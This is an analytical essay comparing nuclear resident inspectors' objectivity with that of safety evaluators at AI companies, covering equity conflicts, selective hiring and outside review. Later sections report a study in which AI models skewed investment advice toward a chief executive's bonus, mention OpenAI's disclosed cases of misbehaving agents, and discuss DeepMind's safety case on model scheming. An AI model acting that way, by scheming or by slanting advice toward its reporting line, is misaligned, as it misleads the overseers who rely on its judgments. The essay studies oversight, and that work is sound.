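The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors full-time at nuclear power plants in 1978. Until then, its regional inspectors had spent only about a quarter of their working time at plants, and much of that on paperwork. Resident inspectors could watch the work directly and respond quickly to an accident.

GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors At Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979) supported using resident as well as regional inspectors but predicted that residents would struggle to stay objective. An inspector would soon know many of the staff by their first names and might come to feel part of the plant. The inspector might then "defend the plant against outsiders", because questions about the plant would seem to reflect on the inspector's own judgment. GAO was predicting both identification with the plant and commitment to earlier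 approvals, but it had no evidence yet that either had happened.

To limit friendships, the NRC's early code of conduct barred inspectors and their families from socialising regularly with plant employees, even in towns where few other people shared the inspectors' background. The NRC (2022) still discourages inspectors from joining social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff.

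GAO looked at the question again in its 1983 report, *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*. The NRC had not found objectivity to be a significant problem. Canada's regulator had kept two inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without making them move, and it had not identified any possible cases of lost objectivity. But GAO acknowledged that the NRC's tests of objectivity were limited, so an inspector could have become more lenient without anyone noticing.

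The NRC's guidelines asked supervisors to look for patterns in an inspector's behaviour. Warning signs included accepting a plant's statements without checking them and reacting protectively when the NRC criticised the plant, both sensible signs that an inspector was siding with the plant. But the guidelines also treated agreeing with regional managers about how serious an event was, and supporting the NRC's final decisions, as good signs. An inspector who was stricter than those managers could therefore appear less objective, which would be a serious flaw in an organisation like the one Beim described.

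GAO opposed forcing inspectors to move. Resident inspectors said they needed one or two years to get to know a plant, and some said that isolated faults they noticed early on later formed patterns that revealed deeper problems. GAO preferred measures such as changing an inspector's supervisor every three years, having supervisors visit monthly, and sending inspectors to other plants for about two weeks at a time. One inspector said it is hard to judge how clean a plant should be without seeing others. Someone who sees only one workplace may gradually accept its standards as normal, even without liking the people there. Short visits elsewhere could correct that while preserving the inspector's local knowledge.

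### Changes to the inspectors' time limit

The NRC has changed its limit on how long resident inspectors can stay at a site several times. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, describes the changes up to the seven-year pilot.

| When the limit changed | Longest normal stay at one plant | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the programme | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
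| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | GAO's warning about losing experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look and broader experience |
| Fiscal year 1998 | 7 years, as a pilot | To save relocation costs |
| 2025 | 10 years | Continued difficulty filling posts |

Staffing and money prompted most of the extensions, although GAO reports that in 1981 the NRC had also concluded that objectivity was not a problem. Callan wrote that experience showed the five-year limit had helped keep inspectors objective, but gave no comparison of inspections early and late in a stay. Few inspectors seem to have been near the limit at the time, so it could have had little direct effect on most of them. In November 1997, senior residents had been at their current plants for an average of 2.1 years, and other residents for 1.4.

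The latest extension followed the same reasoning. Hanson (2025) noted in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that inspectors live in the communities around their plants and that the seven-year limit forced them to move. The decision in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) cites only the difficulty of filling posts and does not mention objectivity.

Officials still pay some attention to the issue. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) lists an investigation into inconsistent guidance on inspectors' assignments and objectivity. The NRC also tracks the measure "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience", which was rated red for 2025. The agency attributed the rating to a government shutdown and expected the measure to recover in 2026. Judging by its name, the measure covers inspectors' range of experience, which may help them stay objective but doesn't show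 whether they have.

A better test would compare what inspectors report early in their stays, what they report late, and what their successors find soon after arriving, as Jin and Lee did with Florida restaurants. Most plants have two residents, so researchers could also compare a newcomer with a longer-serving colleague at the same plant. The move to ten years will eventually provide longer stays to study, but so far the commission has asked its staff to assess only how the change affects recruitment and retention.

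## Safety staff at AI companies: shared mission, equity and technical kinship

Most of the people who judge whether a new AI model is dangerous work for the company that built it, whereas a resident inspector at a nuclear plant works for the government. They often own shares in the company, and many joined because they believe in its mission. They also tend to share the developers' training and tools. No published study seems to have measured whether any of this softens their judgment, so the evidence consists mainly of company documents, a staff survey and public writing by current and former employees.

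### Who judges risk at AI companies

AI companies test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer systems, and for signs that a model would act against its developers' wishes. In-house teams do much of this testing. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes the company's team of that name, which examines what AI systems can do in areas such as cybersecurity and national security and also builds prototype defences. Someone who designs a defence and later judges whether it works faces a self-review threat, even if they aren't close to the developers.

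Companies set the rules for these judgments in safety frameworks, which explain how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. California requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

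| What the framework commits the company to | Score |
|---|---|
| All 65 criteria | Median 18%, from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance as a whole | Median 20% |
| A dedicated executive risk officer | Median 0%; Anthropic 75%; Microsoft, Cohere and G42 25% each |
| A role for internal audit | 0% at seven of the 12 companies |

Most of these frameworks don't mention internal audit, the line of review that answers to the board. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who makes the final decision on significant steps such as pausing development, or who can veto them. An evaluator at such a company may therefore report to someone who also wants the model released, and outsiders can't tell from the framework whether that is so.

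The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that independent reviewers check whether companies follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to such reviews. The reviewers would not judge whether a framework is good enough, and they would depend on interviews with staff, who might censor themselves in front of outsiders. But the paper cites evidence that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. In Burt's experiment, by contrast, office workers said they would be more open with an internal auditor.

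Companies publish little about how closely their evaluators work with developers day to day. Job titles are a poor guide, because "safety staff" covers people who try to make a model safer as well as people who decide whether it is safe enough. The first group has to work closely with developers to do its job, but the same closeness could create a familiarity threat for the second.

### Belief that the company's success is good for safety

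According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's charter is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. An employee who believes Anthropic is doing this has a non-financial reason to want it to succeed. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critical essay published under a pseudonym, lists some of the arguments in the company's favor: that commercial success gives it influence over policy, and that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

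Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, weighed similar arguments before joining. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he argues that AI companies are unusually well placed to do some useful things, such as share credible evidence of danger and set an example in how to test for it. He concluded that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he was less sure than he wanted to be.

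This belief could influence a reviewer's verdict on an ambiguous test result. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a small chance that a model is dangerous, but also that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. The evaluator may decide that releasing the model is the safer choice. They have then lowered the standard, much as Li's biased grant reviewers did for proposals in their own field. This doesn't require overlooking any evidence or liking anyone on the team.

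The reasoning may be correct, since some competitors may be less careful, but it mixes two jobs. An evaluator is supposed to report how dangerous the model is, and whoever decides on the release can then take competitors into account. If the evaluator has already allowed for competitors, the decision-maker may unknowingly count them twice.

A commenter on Vojtěch Kovařík's essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (2025) wrote that employees often think their company's survival reduces the risk of catastrophe because it would use its power better than whoever replaced it. The commenter thought this could be sensible at a company that really would use its power well, but found it worrying that people at so many companies believed it, when they can't all work for the most responsible one.

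Bauer's experiment suggests that shared values alone can bias a reviewer, though reminding the auditors of their profession removed the effect. Safety evaluation is too new to have a long-established professional identity like auditing's. But Bauer's client wanted a particular accounting treatment, whereas an AI company's stated mission includes preventing disasters. Someone who joined to prevent them may be quicker to object than an auditor. When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, he put the chance of AI destroying humanity's future in double digits and wrote that the company itself could play an important part in that outcome.

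### Who joins and who leaves

In his essay, Kovařík asks how a company could take risks that almost none of its employees would choose to take. One of his answers is selective hiring. In an invented example, a project has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and 19 candidates estimate that chance at 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 19%. Their average estimate is correct, but if only the ten who put the risk at 10% or less are willing to join, the average inside the company is 5.5%.

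In this example, the company's reviewers would seem to have adopted its views on their first day, even though nobody had changed their mind or formed a friendship. Comparing insiders' views with outsiders' therefore can't show that working at the company softened anyone's judgment. Rotating the reviewers wouldn't help either, because their replacements would come from the same pool.

Kovařík also describes a coordination problem. If a company replaces anyone who objects with someone who won't, objecting seems pointless, so employees may comply with a decision they all privately think is wrong. Their judgment would be intact, but their reports would not reflect it. He offers these mechanisms as possibilities and doesn't claim to know how much each matters.

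An OpenAI employee who replied to the essay called selective hiring "very real". The employee said that many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join, and that the stress often drives out those who care most. The employee guessed that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff don't take the risk of extinction seriously, and said that most people there, as elsewhere, treat their work as a job. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a shared mission unites staff less at some companies than at others.

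### What Anthropic's staff expect from AI

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its employees and the American public mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults.

| Answer | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
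| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% (workers) |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% (those who use AI at work) |

Nearly everyone an evaluator at Anthropic works with expects very rapid AI progress. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. In both, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. According to the Korean summary, the researchers attribute the gap between the groups to different experience of AI's abilities, not to different theories about the economy.

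The survey doesn't show whether staff think Anthropic's success is good for safety, or whether they judge its models leniently. It also can't separate the effect of working there from the effect of who applies. High expectations could make a reviewer stricter, since a model that might soon make major discoveries might also do serious harm. A more useful survey would cover new evaluators in their first week and again a year later, and compare any change with the change among evaluators outside the company.

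Contact with outsiders may help keep insiders' judgment independent. Carlsmith worried that an AI company could be an echo chamber and planned to keep talking to people with different views. That may be getting harder. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. In Bamber and Iyer's survey, auditors who identified more strongly with their profession were less likely to give way to clients. Safety staff who fall out with peers outside their company could lose a similar source of independence, although nobody has tested this.

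### What a shareholding puts at stake

Shares create a self-interest threat. They would give a reviewer a reason to be lenient even toward developers the reviewer disliked or had never met. Replacing the reviewer wouldn't help if the successor received shares too.

Suppose a reviewer owns $5 million in the company's shares and advises against a release that investors expect. If following that advice lowers the share price by 5%, the reviewer loses $250,000. A reviewer who thinks the advice has a one in five chance of changing the decision would expect to lose $50,000 by giving it.

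Some employees have promised part of their shares to charity. One Anthropic employee, commenting on Carlsmith's post, said the company would match relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. The table shows what the same 5% fall would cost if the company's match were also in shares.

| What the reviewer does with $5 million in shares | Reviewer's own loss | Loss to charities |
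|---|---|---|
| Keeps them all | $250,000 | None |
| Pledges half, without a match | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| Pledges half, matched three to one | $125,000 | $500,000 |

A pledge halves the reviewer's personal loss, but the match raises the total at stake from $250,000 to $625,000. For a reviewer who cares about those charities, the pledge may increase the pressure to approve the release. It also makes that pressure harder to recognise as a conflict of interest, because the money would do good.

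Since Anthropic listed on the stock market, reviewers there have been able to look up what their holdings are worth on any trading day. The company began presenting the offer to investors on 10 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. The Associated Press reported that it sold the shares at $83 each on 19 November and that they rose 17% on the first day. Fortune reported that they fell below the offer price within a week, then stood about 45% above it by 4 December. With swings that large, a reviewer could seldom tell how much a single safety decision had moved the price.

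### OpenAI's exit terms

Equity can also discourage people from criticising a company after they leave. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity (equity they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign, although he said he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back vested equity and that the clause should not have existed. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from the agreements.

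Terms like these affect whether staff report problems, not whether they notice them. They also make departures weaker evidence about safety staff, since someone who left OpenAI quietly before May 2024 may have had no complaints or may have had too much money at stake to voice them.

Carlsmith settled the rules on his public writing before he joined Anthropic. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely about AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He acknowledged that informal pressure could still restrain him, and said that being unable to write what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

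### The case for paying evaluators in cash

Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, argued in 2024 that companies should pay their risk evaluators in cash. He repeated the argument in a comment on Carlsmith's post, writing that people in such jobs should make sure they won't lose huge sums if they conclude that further training or deployment is unsafe. He thought people with influence over risk assessments would ideally own no shares in any AI company, but that shares in their own employer posed the more extreme conflict because they have far more influence over that company's value.

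The first objection to the 2024 proposal was its cost. One critic estimated that paying 1,000 technical staff entirely in cash would take an extra $600 million a year, or about $600,000 each. But the proposal covers only evaluators, and at that rate 50 of them would cost $30 million a year. Large companies can also raise cash by selling shares to investors. Anthropic's listing weakens the objection further, because the market price makes it easy to calculate a cash salary of equal value.

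A more practical difficulty is deciding who counts as an evaluator. Engineers and managers whose advice informs the company's decisions have the same conflict of interest, and usually nobody proposes paying all of them in cash. A separate pay scheme would also make it harder to move into and out of evaluation, although that might be an advantage if frequent moves threaten independence.

Another objection is that colleagues may find a warning more persuasive from an evaluator who owns shares than from one who doesn't, because stopping a release would cost the evaluator money too. One commenter thought this would work inside a company but not with the public, who can't easily tell what is in the company's interest. The argument also assumes that the evaluator gives the warning, which owning shares discourages.

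### Carlsmith's answer and the dispute about bias

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, and decided to take the shares for the time being. He wanted to be able to donate the money, but he also considered his personal security, freedom in his later career and helping his family. He planned to organise his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, and to give up the shares if he later decided he should. He also pointed out that an employee without shares may still avoid annoying people to protect a salary.

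Carlsmith distinguished several rules. A company could pay everyone in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay comparable. If it did neither, safety staff could face pressure to refuse their shares and accept much lower pay than their colleagues. He worried that this would push strong researchers who care about money into capability work, which makes models more powerful. That objection doesn't apply to Scholl's proposal if the cash makes up for the missing shares.

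Another Anthropic employee replied that their shares made almost no difference to their decisions. They couldn't remember ever thinking about the share price when arguing internally for things that would cost the company money. They considered other sources of bias much larger, including their social circle, a stable high-status job and a wish not to hurt people's feelings. Most of these are familiarity threats. The employee also argued that giving up their own shares would achieve little, since colleagues held far more and would donate to similar causes.

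Someone else answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The experiments by Moore and colleagues support this, because the agents greatly underestimated their own bias. But the experiments also partly support the employee, because agents on a fixed fee were biased too.

In records of factory audits, who paid for the audit had about twice the estimated effect of whether the auditor had been there before, which makes it harder to dismiss money as an influence. But the money was a fee to an auditing company, and a returning auditor might have spent only a few days at the factory. An evaluator at an AI company owns shares in it and has daily contact with its developers, so both effects could be larger there.

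No leading AI company appears to have published a rule requiring its risk evaluators to be paid in cash rather than equity. Carlsmith's post shows that Anthropic had no such rule covering all safety-related roles in late 2025. Paying in cash would remove only the part of the conflict that depends on the share price, because the company would still employ the evaluators and could promote or dismiss them.

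### Shared training, tools and careers

Safety and capability researchers belong to largely the same technical community, and some move between the two fields. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety while at Google and later led research at OpenAI. Evaluators and developers often read the same papers, write papers together and use the same internal software. A developer may be an evaluator's former co-author or future manager.

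A shared technical background probably helps evaluators find problems, as a shared field seemed to help the experts in Boudreau and colleagues' grant competition. An evaluator who has trained models knows which test results are suspicious and where a developer might have taken shortcuts. But those experts read anonymous proposals, while an evaluator knows whose work is under review and may soon need that developer's help.

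In a reply to Kovařík's essay, an OpenAI employee describes another way safety work moves closer to product work. Safety research gets much more support inside the company if it also improves a model's abilities or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product, so researchers choose their topics accordingly. This incentive could lead them to share the developers' priorities without becoming fond of the developers, and a new researcher would face it too.

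Automation is making inside knowledge more valuable. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. An embedded reviewer can at least see which automated checks people rely on and which results they never read. An outsider would struggle to work this out from documents.

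However, evaluators who share the developers' tools also share their blind spots. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more and another who says staff must ask one copy of a model to read another's output. If evaluators do the same, they may miss whatever the model misses, no matter how independent they are of the developers.

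Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors embedded in the company, but organisationally independent of it, should question researchers about their work, much as examiners do in a doctoral oral exam. The researchers would have to explain the design and how the code behaves without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on that contribution would stop until they could, and repeated failures would suspend the team's right to release anything. The auditors would follow the work as it developed, so the arrangement could preserve much of the detection gain while removing some of the career pressure. But they would still get to know the researchers, and nobody has yet tested whether auditors would remain willing to fail people they knew.

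AI models now do some reviewing, so their place in a company's hierarchy could also matter. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models, several of them small or old by late 2026 standards, for advice on investments at an invented company. Cutting an investment would sometimes earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. The bonus increased recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points of the budget among models told they reported to the chief executive, and by 4.3 points among those told they reported to an outside auditor. The 3.8-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065, one-sided), although a comparison that also included models reporting to the board gave clearer evidence of a difference. Five of the eight models cut significantly more when the chief executive would get a bonus, and an instruction to ignore the bonus removed most of the effect in the four models they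 retested. The models had no shares and no history with the executive, so this resembles an effect of the reporting line more than of familiarity. Replacing a human evaluator with a model that reports to the same manager may not make the review independent, although the study doesn't show that current models judge safety tests leniently.

### Resignations

Some safety staff have clearly kept their independent judgment. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, had worked closely with developers for years when he resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign shows that a large shareholding doesn't silence everyone either.

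These cases show that the three ties can fail to soften a reviewer's judgment, but not how often, because people who gradually change their minds and stay don't write resignation letters. If the strictest evaluators leave, the average remaining evaluator is also more lenient, even though nobody's judgment has changed. Similarly, the auditors who keep a client for decades may be those who never troubled it.

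The OpenAI employee who replied to Kovařík knew of only one person whom the company had arguably dismissed for acting on concerns about extinction, and called the circumstances complicated. Most of the others who left had done so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. They complained that the company didn't act on their judgment, which is a different problem from losing that judgment. Leike joined Anthropic soon after resigning, so a resignation may also be better evidence about one employer than about working inside AI companies in general.

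### Unfavourable findings that companies publish

AI companies have also detected and disclosed failures of their own models. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic and OpenAI of incidents involving unreleased models. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving.

Outsiders don't know how many problems staff found that the company didn't publish, or that nobody recorded. Nineteen disclosures could be nearly all the serious cases or a small fraction of them. A company may also gain a reputation for honesty by disclosing an incident after fixing its cause. It would be more revealing to know how often evaluators advised against a release, and how often the company released the model anyway.

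### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six outsiders then examined it for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They contacted the company only to clarify the main claim beforehand and to invite comments on a draft near the end.

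Google DeepMind's case concerned scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of what it is and where it is running) and the stealth of a top human expert.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, so it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

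The outside team found the first step poorly supported. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe damage, but the reviewers found no detailed evidence for this in the paper. They also found counter-examples: in 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012, an error in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. If a model could do comparable damage without great stealth, its lack of stealth doesn't show that it is safe.

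The reviewers also found gaps in the scope of the case. It did not define severe harm, explain whether "the model" included the tools and safeguards around it, or specify which Google staff would use it and for what. They couldn't tell whether the company had relied on the case in deciding to release the model or had written it only as research. But they praised its clear structure and thoughtful tests, and thought it more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model.

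This is good evidence that outsiders can find important weaknesses in work that a company's own experts considered fit to publish, but much weaker evidence that closeness caused those weaknesses. The reviewers came partly from safety engineering, where people routinely ask for definitions and hazard analyses that AI researchers may never have learned to write. Someone with that training inside Google DeepMind might have raised the same objections. Some of the missing material may also exist in documents the company didn't publish.

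A fairer test of closeness would give the same draft and internal documents to embedded evaluators and equally qualified outsiders, then compare the flaws each group reported. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and the DeepMind reviewers say their own work differs from METR's partly in how little contact they had with the developer. Neither exercise included a matched group of insiders, so neither can show how many of the flaws the company's own evaluators missed and how many they noticed but let pass.
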